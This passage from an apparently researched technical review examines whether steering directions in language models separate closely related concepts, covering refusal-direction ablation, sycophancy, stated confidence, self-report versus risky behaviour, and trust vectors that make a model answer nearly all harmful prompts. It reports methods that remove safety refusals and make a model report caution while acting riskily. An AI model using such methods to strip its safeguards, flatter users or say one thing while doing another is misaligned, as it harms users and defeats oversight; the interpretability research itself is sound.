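A stricter test is to remove one direction and check whether the other is still as strongly present in every layer. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, call two directions v and w representationally independent if both of these hold at every layer:

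cos(h, v) = cos(h with w ablated, v)
cos(h, w) = cos(h with v ablated, w)

The researcher ablates the direction throughout the model, so each layer computes its contribution from activations that no longer have a component along it. The test can therefore detect the neuron that reads e₁ and writes e₂. Normally this neuron changes the activation (1, 0) to (1, 1), but if the researcher ablates e₁, the neuron's input is 0 and the reading along e₂ stays at 0.

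Requiring exactly equal cosines is too strict, because ablation also shortens the activation, which can change its cosine with other directions. For example, the cosine between (2, 1) and (1, 0) is 0.89. Removing the second entry leaves (2, 0) and raises the cosine to 1, although the raw reading along (1, 0) is still 2. This distortion is usually small in a space with thousands of dimensions, where one direction tends to account for little of an activation's length. Researchers still need to decide how much change to allow, and it helps to compare the raw readings as well.

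Wollschläger and colleagues used this test on refusal. They took the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests as one refusal direction, and trained a second that was exactly orthogonal to it. On 128 harmful requests, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers, so the two were not independent despite being orthogonal.

They then trained new directions with an added penalty for any such change. In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting direction and the mean difference barely affected each other. Repeating the search produced several directions independent of the mean difference and of one another. Each affected refusal more than random vectors did, though directions found later had weaker effects. Removing several of these directions together had a larger effect than removing one, but removing mean differences from several layers together did not increase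 the effect. This suggests that the new directions act on partly different mechanisms.

They also found whole regions of refusal directions. A concept cone contains every combination of a set of basis vectors with weights that are zero or positive:

r = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + cₙbₙ, where no c is negative

In every model tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions affected refusal, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. The basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal by construction and all control refusal, so two directions with a cosine of exactly 0 can control the same behaviour.

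The independent directions all affect refusal, so passing this test does not show that two directions affect different behaviours. A "trust" vector and a "compliance" vector could be representationally independent even if both only make refusals less common. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they note may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. The test also covers only the removal of directions, and they measured its effects only at the last token of the request.

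Two concepts may be separable even if removing the direction for one affects the other. For example, if a model normally uses trust to decide whether to comply, removing the trust direction will weaken activity along the compliance direction in later layers. Researchers might still be able to change compliance alone, or to change trust while holding compliance fixed.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests whether two moral-reasoning directions are independent by steering a model with one at an earlier layer and the other at a later layer, then swapping them. The swap made an average difference of 0.719, compared with 0.915 for 100 pairs of random directions. The paper reports p < 0.0001, but the result was at the 8th percentile of the random pairs. This means about 8 in 100 random pairs were at least as insensitive to order, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. The test is also flawed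 in principle, because swapping two identical directions would make no difference, so they would be scored as perfectly independent.

### The cross-effect matrix

The most direct test is to steer each concept in turn and measure all of them. A cross-effect matrix has one row for each concept that researchers steer and one column for each concept or behaviour that they measure. Here is an invented example for trust and compliance, with changes in percentage points:

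| Steered concept | Accepts the user's claim | Does what the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +35 | +3 |
| Compliance | +2 | +40 |

The entries on the diagonal are the intended effects, and the others are side effects. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the ideal, called causal selectivity. Moving an activation along the direction for one concept should leave the probability of every separable concept z exactly as it was:

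P(z | h + αv) = P(z | h)

No real experiment will give a side effect of exactly zero, so researchers need a measure of how close they are. A simple one is

selectivity ratio = |off-target change| / |on-target change|

A ratio of 0 means no side effect, and a ratio of 1 means the side effect is as large as the intended effect. In the example, the ratio is 3/35 ≈ 0.09 for trust and 2/40 = 0.05 for compliance. In the earlier table of vectors for concept A, the ratio is 0.8 for the mean difference, 0.8 after the projection and 0 for the crossed design.

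Some papers invert the ratio. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the target feature by the average movement of all the others and calls the result ablation specificity. A value near 1 then means the ablation did general damage. *Rule vs. Consequence* reports ratios below 1 for its ablations and concludes that it has not shown the directions to be necessary.

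The ratio makes sense only if the two changes are in comparable units, because a change of 10 points may be large for one behaviour and trivial for another. Researchers can divide each column by the largest change that an explicit prompt instruction can produce. The prompts should also leave room for both behaviours to rise and fall, and researchers should steer in both directions. If the model already complies with 98% of the requests, steering with trust can raise compliance by at most 2 points, and the vector will look selective whatever it contains.

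The columns should also measure what the model writes. Marinov and colleagues found that adding their language directions changed the relative probabilities of words but gave limited control over the generated text. Likewise, a reading along the compliance direction is a poor substitute for measuring whether the model complies, especially if the direction came from data in which trust and compliance went together. The person or model judging trust needs a definition that does not depend on whether the reply helps. Otherwise, the scoring itself will create a link between the trust and compliance columns.

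Averages can hide side effects. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, larger increases and decreases partly cancelled out, leaving small net changes. A cross-effect matrix should therefore report how many replies change each way, as well as the difference.

Suppose the trust row showed +35 and +28 instead. The trust vector may contain some compliance, or trust itself may make the model more willing to help. To find out which, researchers can first measure the reading along the compliance direction at the layer where they steer. Adding αv changes the reading along a unit vector w by exactly α(v·w) at that layer, and any further change must come from later layers. Researchers can also add the trust vector while holding the reading along the compliance direction at its normal value in all later layers. If compliance then stops rising but trust still rises, the side effect passed through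 the compliance direction. Both checks need a compliance direction from a crossed design, because an ordinary mean difference would include some trust.

### How small must a side effect be?

Researchers should choose the limit before they see the results. The acceptable side effect depends on how they plan to use the vector, so no single limit suits every case. A limit of 0.2, for instance, allows one unit of side effect for every five units of intended effect.

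Researchers first need to show that the intended effect is real by comparing it with the effect of random vectors of the same length, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) does. Galeone and colleagues made this comparison with 100 random vectors when they tested a direction that stops Gemma 2 2B from putting code markers around its data. The direction worked on every query, and none of the random vectors had any effect. If the intended effect is no larger than that of random vectors, the selectivity ratio is meaningless because its denominator is noise.

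The same prompts should then be run with and without steering, so that each prompt serves as its own control. For a yes-or-no behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues measure the change as

change = share of replies that start to show the behaviour − share that stop

Its standard error for n prompts is

√[(share that start + share that stop − change²) / n]

Suppose researchers steer with the trust vector on 400 prompts. The model starts to accept the user's claim on 38% of them and stops accepting it on 3%, a net increase of 35 percentage points. It starts to comply on 7% and stops complying on 4%, a net increase of 3 points. The 90% confidence interval for each change extends 1.645 standard errors on either side. The next table compares these intervals with those from 100 prompts with the same percentages.

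| Number of prompts | Change in trust | Change in compliance | Largest plausible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30.6 to 39.4 points | 0.3 to 5.7 points | 5.7 / 30.6 ≈ 0.19 |
| 100 | 26.2 to 43.8 points | −2.4 to 8.4 points | 8.4 / 26.2 ≈ 0.32 |

The last column shows the largest plausible side effect divided by the smallest plausible intended effect. With 400 prompts, this ratio is below the limit of 0.2, so the vector passes. With 100 prompts, it is above the limit, so the experiment is inconclusive.

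A standard significance test would suggest the opposite. With 100 prompts, the interval for compliance includes zero, so a researcher might report that steering had no significant side effect. With 400 prompts, it excludes zero, and the researcher might report that the concepts are entangled. But significance depends on the sample size as well as the size of the effect, so it doesn't show whether the side effect is large or small. The upper limit on the ratio shows how large the side effect could plausibly be, and collecting more data makes it easier to show that a small side effect is small.

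Larger matrices need a correction for the number of comparisons. Ten concepts give 90 side effects to check, so with a 5% error rate in each check, about four or five wrong verdicts should be expected. Teneggi and Sulam test many concepts in image classifiers and control the expected share of their findings that are false. The same kind of correction applies here.

A pass is more conclusive than a failure. If both rows pass, researchers have found one intervention that changes trust with little effect on compliance and another that does the reverse, which is what separability requires. The result holds only for the prompts, strengths and behaviours they tested, and a concept they did not measure may still have changed. If a row fails, that vector is not selective, but a better one may exist. In the example with concepts A and B, the ordinary mean difference fails with a ratio of 0.8, but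 a crossed design on the same model gives a vector with no side effect.

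## What have tests on other closely related concepts found?

Researchers have tried to separate four other groups of concepts that are about as easy to confuse as trust and compliance. In each case they found directions that were far from parallel, at least in some layers or models, but steering with them did not always have separate effects.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a direction that seems to represent refusal may represent harmfulness instead. The question arose from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed one direction for each chat model, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models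 refuse harmless ones. The researchers concluded that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. But a harmfulness direction would pass the same two tests if representing a request as harmful causes the model to refuse it.

The contrast set can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the two usually occur together in it, like concepts A and B in the earlier example. If harmfulness adds (1, 0) to an activation, the decision to refuse adds (0, 1), and the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, the mean difference is (1, 0.9).

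Recording the activations at a different token changes the proportions of the two concepts in the vector, but the vector still mixes them. If refusal is only a fifth as strong at the end of the request, the vector from that token is (1, 0.18). If harmfulness is only a fifth as strong at the end of the full prompt, the vector from there is (0.2, 0.9). The cosine between these vectors is 0.39, even though the concepts are orthogonal. It would be 1 if both tokens held the same mixture. The cosine therefore depends on both the angle between the concepts and how differently the two tokens mix them.

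Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes markers that the chat format adds after the request. Accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Refused harmless requests showed the same switch, so the activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt.

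Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so measuring refusal alone could not distinguish the two directions.

To get opposite effects from the two directions, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Treating a request as harmful should lead to "Certainly", while a push towards words of refusal should lead to "No". With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

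A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making words of refusal more likely. Their examples with harmful requests fit this explanation, since the model answered "Certainly" without steering and "No" with the refusal direction added. If the "No" reflected the model's judgement, adding the refusal direction would have made a harmful request seem harmless. The direction more likely just promoted the word "No".

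Later work found that the angle between the two directions depends on the layer and the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closely aligned at mid-depth and furthest apart in late layers. The paper extracted both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the two token positions that Zhao and colleagues had used. The alignment at mid-depth could therefore mean that the model represents a single concept there, or that both tokens hold a similar mixture of two concepts.

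Chua and colleagues also computed directions from the model's replies. For refusal, they contrasted refusals with harmful replies to the same requests, so the request could not explain the difference. In a late layer, the prompt and reply directions for the same concept were aligned, while directions for different concepts were almost orthogonal. At mid-depth, all four directions lay close to a single axis. They found the same structure in five model families.

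Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found no such coupling at mid-depth in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They extracted the harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones, and the refusal direction by contrasting replies that refused with replies that complied. The cosine between the two directions stayed within 0.10 of zero at every layer. For single languages at a middle layer, it ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil.

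The harmfulness and refusal directions also had different effects. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction throughout the reply, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted, but only 4% of harmless requests. A random vector of the same length made it refuse about 13% of those harmful requests. Adding the refusal direction did not reliably cause refusals, although the researchers tried it in only a few cases. The refusal direction may reflect a decision the model has already made.

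Other papers also report low cosines between the harmfulness and refusal directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS. It also found that refusal depends on harmfulness in two of the four models it examined and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. But *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) dropped its claim that harm and refusal are separate features. That claim rested on a cosine of about 0.1, and a crossed design showed that refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests had distorted the result.

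Distinct directions can also have similar effects, as with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering with each of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

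The evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately is good, because it includes the exceptional requests as well as the angles between the directions. The evidence for separate control is incomplete. Steering can apparently make a model refuse without changing its judgement of harm, but these experiments do not show a change in judgement without a change in refusal. Changing only the judgement would be difficult if models normally use it to decide whether to refuse.

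### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Researchers often measure one form of it and draw conclusions about sycophancy in general. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three behaviours share a mechanism. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 = 5, while genuine agreement is repeating a true one. Sycophantic praise is flattering the user, whether or not the claim is true.

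Their data came from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. They varied whether the user's claim was true independently of whether the reply contained praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so its agreement with a false claim could not be explained by an inability to answer the question. To keep the praise vector from representing just a few stock words, they varied the wording and included neutral phrases such as "perfectly adequate".

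In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers. The cosine began to fall around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Agreement could be distinguished from disagreement in the early layers, but sycophantic agreement could be distinguished from genuine agreement only in later layers, where the AUROC exceeded 0.97.

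Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. But a model with only one agreement signal could produce the same angles if it also had a signal for whether the claim is true. Write each example as (agrees, claim is true), and suppose all four combinations are equally common. Genuine agreement is (1, 1) and sycophantic agreement is (1, 0). Subtracting the average of the other three combinations from each gives

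genuine: (1, 1) − (0.33, 0.33) = (0.67, 0.67)
sycophantic: (1, 0) − (0.33, 0.67) = (0.67, −0.67)

These vectors are orthogonal, although they share the same agreement signal. If the truth signal is s times as strong as the agreement signal, their cosine is

(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

The cosine is close to 1 in early layers, where the model has computed little about whether the claim is true, and falls to 0 when the two signals are equally strong. It falls from 0.99 to 0.07 when s grows from 0.07 to 0.93. The angles therefore can't show whether the model has one mechanism for agreement or two.

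To find out, the researchers steered three models with each direction. The table shows the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Intended change | Largest side effect | Ratio of side effect to intended change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
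| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 0.20 |

Most of the ratios are low, but this test left little room for steering one kind of agreement to change the other. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers steered towards sycophantic agreement in one case and away from genuine agreement in the other. A single direction for both kinds of agreement would have looked selective in each case. Adding it would raise agreement with false claims while agreement with true claims stayed near its maximum, and subtracting it would lower agreement with true claims while agreement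 with false claims stayed near zero.

Steering towards praise does not have this problem, because it could have raised agreement with false claims or lowered agreement with true ones. It barely changed either in the Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed agreement more, but it also had a larger effect on praise.

A harder test used questions from TruthfulQA in which the user suggests an answer, often a common misconception. Without steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with misinformation, so there was room for steering to raise or lower the rate. Vennemeyer and colleagues measure selectivity as the intended change divided by the largest side effect, counting any side effect below one percentage point as one point. Selectivity was 4.5 for sycophantic agreement (a side effect of about 22% of the intended change), 2.9 for genuine agreement (about 34%) and 14.3 for praise (at most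 7%). The two kinds of agreement were therefore much less separate here than in the simpler tests.

They also used SYCON-Bench, a set of conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false belief. Steering with the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns earlier with the genuine-agreement vector. The vectors differed less in their effect on how often the model reversed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation, respectively. Neither vector affected praise.

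Steering also remained selective after the researchers removed the other two behaviours' directions from each vector. This adds little evidence where the vectors were already almost orthogonal. The experiments are strong evidence that praise and agreement are separable. They also show different effects for sycophantic and genuine agreement on some tests, but they don't show that the two have independent mechanisms.

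### Answer probability and stated confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer or the confidence it states when asked. Users often treat stated confidence as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether stated confidence instead reflects how likely the model is to stand by the answer.

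In the main experiments, four models answered multiple-choice questions. In a separate step, each model rated its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to the user or abstain. Kumaran compared the confidence ratings with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, after calibrating that probability on other questions.

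Across eight model-dataset combinations, stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 AUROC. For answer probability, the difference was only about 0.02. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could explain, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

Kumaran found each direction by ranking questions on one measure and taking the mean difference between the top 100 and bottom 100, without crossing the two measures. In Gemma 4 31B, the measures had a rank correlation of only 0.18, yet their directions had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that best predicted abstention. In Gemma 3 27B, the rank correlation was 0.32 and the cosine reached about 0.80.

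Kumaran then defined a shared part and two unique parts. If p is the vector for answer probability, c is the vector for stated confidence, and p̂ and ĉ are the same vectors scaled to length 1, these are

shared = ½(p̂ + ĉ)
unique to answer probability = p − (p·ĉ)ĉ
unique to stated confidence = c − (c·p̂)p̂

Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the part unique to stated confidence made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention, but by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering along the part unique to answer probability also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran steered only with the unique parts, so the effect of the shared part is unknown. Kumaran did not steer Gemma 3 because its two vectors were too similar for the unique parts to be easy to interpret.

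Projecting one vector out of another can leave a side effect of the opposite sign, as the earlier example with concepts A and B showed. Here that side effect works against the observed increase in abstention. Suppose c = (1, a) and p = (a, 1), where the first entry is stated confidence and the second is answer probability. A cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 then means that a is between about 0.18 and 0.26. The part unique to stated confidence points along (1, −a), so steering along it towards low confidence also slightly raises answer probability, which should make the model abstain less.

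The experiment shows that each unique part can affect abstention, although Kumaran compared the results with the unsteered model rather than with random vectors. It does not show that the two kinds of confidence are separable, because both interventions changed the same behaviour. A fuller test would produce a cross-effect matrix with columns for the model's ratings and its answer probabilities.

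### What a model says about risk and what it does

Asking a model how it would behave takes less work than testing its behaviour, but it works only if the answers and the behaviour have a common cause. Earlier studies compared a model's replies to different prompts and found gaps between its answers and its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, instead applied the same steering vector while a model answered questionnaires and while it made risky choices.

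The tests used four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose how many cards to turn over when some cards carried a loss, and in another it chose how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. The self-report measures were a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take part in risky activities. Results were calculated from the probabilities of possible answers, so random variation in the model's wording did not affect them.

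The nine extraction methods fell into four families, based on where the contrast came from. The table shows each family's median effect, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The researchers counted an individual effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations in the intended direction.

| Source of the contrast | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
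| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 6.2 | 6.9 for personality, 33.4 for risky activities |
| The model's own choices in a task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 tests, but behaviour in none of 40. Vectors from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but their effects on self-report were weak and inconsistent. Varying the steering strength from half to eight times the main setting did not increase the number of families that reliably changed both self-report and behaviour.

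Vectors built from instructions seemed to be the exception, since they changed behaviour in 11 of 16 tests and self-report in 24 of 32. But one instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so its vector could simply have steered the model towards larger numbers. To check, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 directions for confounds such as quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from each steering vector. The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, and the remaining effect did not exceed the threshold at any strength. Vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%.

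Even those vectors may not represent a general willingness to take risks, because they had only 7% of their original effect when applied to the other task. The card boards on which a model turned over many cards may also have offered better odds, so the vector could partly represent a favourable board.

Pairs of vectors that changed the same output had an average absolute cosine 0.41 higher than pairs that changed different outputs. When the researchers removed the directions that affected self-report from the vectors that affected behaviour, those vectors kept 92% to 97% of their effect, depending on the family. The instruction vectors kept all of their effect on self-report when the researchers removed the own-choice directions from them.

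The instruction and own-choice vectors depended on some of the same later processing, even though they overlapped little. They kept 92% of their effects on behaviour when the researchers removed each family's directions from the other's vectors, but only 61% and 40%, respectively, when the researchers removed those directions from the model's activations throughout the run.

The researchers also tested whether they could make self-report and behaviour move together or apart. They combined a behaviour vector B and a self-report vector S, both of length 1, and rescaled the result to length 1:

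v = (1 − β)B + sβS, where s is +1 or −1

The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. With s = +1, self-report and behaviour moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could report more caution while taking more risk. Moving the two outputs apart worked 14 percentage points less often than moving them together, so they were not completely independent. This gap ranged from zero in Qwen to 29 points in Ministral.

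This is the clearest case of selective control among the four. For the three families that mainly changed one output, the weaker median effect in the table was about 4% to 11% as large as the stronger one. This shows that the two outputs can be changed largely separately, but not that the model has separate concepts of risk for talking and acting. The weak transfer between tasks suggests that even "risk-taking behaviour" may combine several concepts.

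### Why the layer, token position and contrast set matter

The four cases used different measures, so their cosines and effect sizes are not directly comparable. The table compares what each experiment could establish.

| Concepts | How the data separated them | Angle between directions | Effects of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness and refusal | Exceptional requests, or a separate contrast for each concept | Close at mid-depth in one model, almost orthogonal throughout another | Harmfulness changes judgement and refusal, while refusal mainly changes the wording |
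| Agreement and praise | Truth and praise varied independently | Almost orthogonal throughout | Mostly selective |
| Sycophantic and genuine agreement | True and false claims | Almost parallel in early layers, almost orthogonal later | Partly selective on harder tests |
| Answer probability and stated confidence | Separate rankings of the same questions | Moderate overlap in one model, high overlap in another | Both unique parts affect abstention |
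| Self-reported and actual risk-taking | Descriptions of people, or the model's choices | Mostly separate | Selective, but narrow |

The layer matters because early layers may not yet have computed the information that separates two concepts. This would explain why the directions for the two kinds of agreement start out almost parallel. Later layers do not always separate concepts better. The agreement directions moved closer again towards the end of the model, while the harmfulness and refusal directions were furthest apart there. In both cases, a researcher who measured the angle at only one layer could have concluded that the concepts were separate or that they were not, depending on the layer.

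Token position matters for a similar reason. Before the model has answered, there is little for an abstention or correctness direction to represent. In Gemma 4, a probe at the last token of the question predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.68, while a probe just after the model's answer reached 0.94. At that later position, the directions for abstention and correctness were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01).

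The way researchers combine activations across tokens can change the direction. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed two vectors from harmful and harmless requests at the same layer of the same models. One used the highest value of each activation entry across the prompt, and the other used only the last token's activations. The vectors were 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine of about 0.29. Each still detected harmful requests with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when tested on activations taken by the other method.

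Llorente-Saguer calls both vectors harm directions, but the last-token vector is built in the same way as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Another paper could therefore present the same two vectors as evidence that harm and refusal are separate, rather than as two encodings of harm. Harmful requests were also almost as easy to detect in versions of the models that no longer refused them (AUROC differed by at most 0.003). This result supports a separate representation of harm more directly than the angle between the vectors does.

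The choice of contrast set mattered most in the risk experiments. When the set used the model's own choices instead of descriptions of people, the vector changed the opposite output from the one it had changed before.

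## Are trust in the user and compliance with requests separate?

Trust in the user and compliance are different behaviours, but it is not yet known whether they have separate directions. Two 2026 studies built vectors for trust in the user, and in both, steering a model towards trust made it refuse fewer harmful requests. This may be because trust influences the decision to comply, or because the trust vectors still contained some compliance.

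### What trust means

The usual definition of trust comes from research on organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. For a language model, the vulnerability is that its answer will be wrong or harmful if the user's claim is false.

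Trust depends partly on how trusting someone is in general and partly on how they perceive the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the relevant area, benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, and integrity is keeping to principles the truster accepts. Mayer and colleagues argue that each can vary independently of the others. For example, a well-meaning mentor may be incompetent. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) tests whether language models' trust in people depends on the same three properties.

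Mayer and colleagues also warn against confusing trust with cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a manager would punish any betrayal. Trust also differs from taking a risk, which depends on both trust and how large the risk seems. A model might check a user's claim before deleting files but not before formatting a poem, even if it trusts the user equally in both cases.

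Suppose a user tells a hardware shop's assistant that an alcove is 80 cm wide and asks for a list of shelves to cut. All four combinations of trust and compliance are possible:

| | Helps | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim | Lists shelves for an 80 cm alcove. | Accepts the width, but explains that the shop allows it to answer only questions about paint. |
| Doubts the claim | Lists the shelves, but adds 2 cm to each for trimming in case the width is wrong. | Points out that the user gave another width earlier, and explains that it can answer only questions about paint. |

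In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained a model that distrusts its users but still helps them. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports that differed only in the motives they attributed to users of AI chatbots. The copy trained on texts about exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of benign requests, while no other version did so for more than 2%. But its helpfulness score on those benign requests was only slightly lower than the original model's (0.79 compared with 0.87), and its score on malicious requests was higher (0.27 compared with 0.03).

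But fine-tuning also raised the same copy's score on a test of manipulative and callous traits, so it may have helped malicious users because it had learned to treat exploitation as normal. The experiment shows that suspicion does not always lead to refusal, but it does not identify separate directions for trust and compliance.

Kumar and colleagues also found that two copies of a model can predict nearly the same return from a user but risk different amounts. They used a game in which the model sends money to a user and may get some back. One copy had been trained on helpful users and the other on exploitative ones, and both saw a record of ten generous exchanges by an AI user. Both predicted a return of about $15 if they sent everything, but the copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the other sent $3.70. Asking a model whether a user is trustworthy may therefore be a poor way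 to measure how much it relies on that user.

### Trust vectors from a forum study

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) found that steering a model's representation of its user affected its refusals more than steering refusal directly did. In the 2026 forum study mentioned earlier, trust vectors reduced refusals in a small Llama model more than a compliance vector did, and the author tried to separate trust from compliance.

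The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and, for some tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another model wrote two sets of 1,200 conversations in which users asked for restricted information or for help with technology that could be misused. In one set, the assistant helped trustworthy users and refused manipulative ones, so trust and compliance coincided. In the other set, the assistant refused everyone. The study took its trust vectors from the weights of linear probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of user. Its compliance vector was the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. It also used versions of the trust vectors with the compliance component projected out.

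Adding any of the trust vectors, including those from the always-refusing set and those with compliance projected out, made the smaller model respond to almost all of 200 harmful prompts. Subtracting them had less effect. On 100 harmless requests that resembled attempts to get around safeguards, reversing the compliance vector caused many refusals, while subtracting a trust vector left the refusal rate close to normal, especially in the larger model. The author concluded that the trust and compliance vectors are distinct.

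The always-refusing set is a weaker control than it seems. The author recorded activations just before the assistant's final reply, so the refusal written into that reply could not affect them. The activations could, however, reflect Llama's own tendency to help or refuse, and Llama may have been more likely to help the trustworthy users. Refusals earlier in a conversation might have weakened this difference, but the author did not check whether they removed it.

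Projecting the compliance vector out of a trust vector doesn't solve the problem either. A vector extracted from harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that a model can have several refusal directions at right angles to one another, so removing one from a trust vector leaves any others in place. Projection can also overcorrect and reverse the side effect, but here that would have increased refusals, so it can't explain why they fell.

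The result of subtracting trust is hard to interpret because it did not clearly produce distrust. In another test, the author gave the smaller model short self-descriptions by users and asked whether each user was trustworthy. The model called even openly deceptive users trustworthy when the trust vector was added, but when it was subtracted, the model became evasive and said it could not tell, instead of calling them untrustworthy. If subtracting the vector doesn't make a model distrust its user, we would not expect more refusals, whether or not trust and compliance are separate.

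The vectors also produced different styles of reply. With the compliance vector, the model mostly answered harmful requests directly, while with the trust vectors it more often presented the request as serving a good purpose or moved to a safer topic. This difference suggests that trust and compliance are separate, but vectors can produce different styles without representing different concepts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that several refusal directions led to similar refusal rates but different styles of refusing.

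The author shares some of these doubts. The vector might make the model view every request favourably instead of making it trust the user. That would fit the finding that, with the vector added, the model judged users "trustworthy" when they had mentioned only neutral traits such as their eye colour. The training conversations also covered only topics with plausible professional uses, so the vector may represent a scientific or educational setting. The author chose each vector's steering strength by a rough manual search, so it means little that the trust vectors reduced refusals more than the compliance vector did.

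### Pairs in which both replies help

A stronger approach removes refusal from the data. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to write 2,000 conversations covering ability, benevolence and integrity. Each has a trusting and a distrusting reply, and both replies help the user. In one conversation, a user asks how tightly to fasten certain bolts on a 2018 Camry, and the assistant answers 13 newton-metres. The user replies that an email from the manufacturer gives 18. The trusting reply accepts 18, while the distrusting reply recommends 18 only if the updated sheet confirms it.

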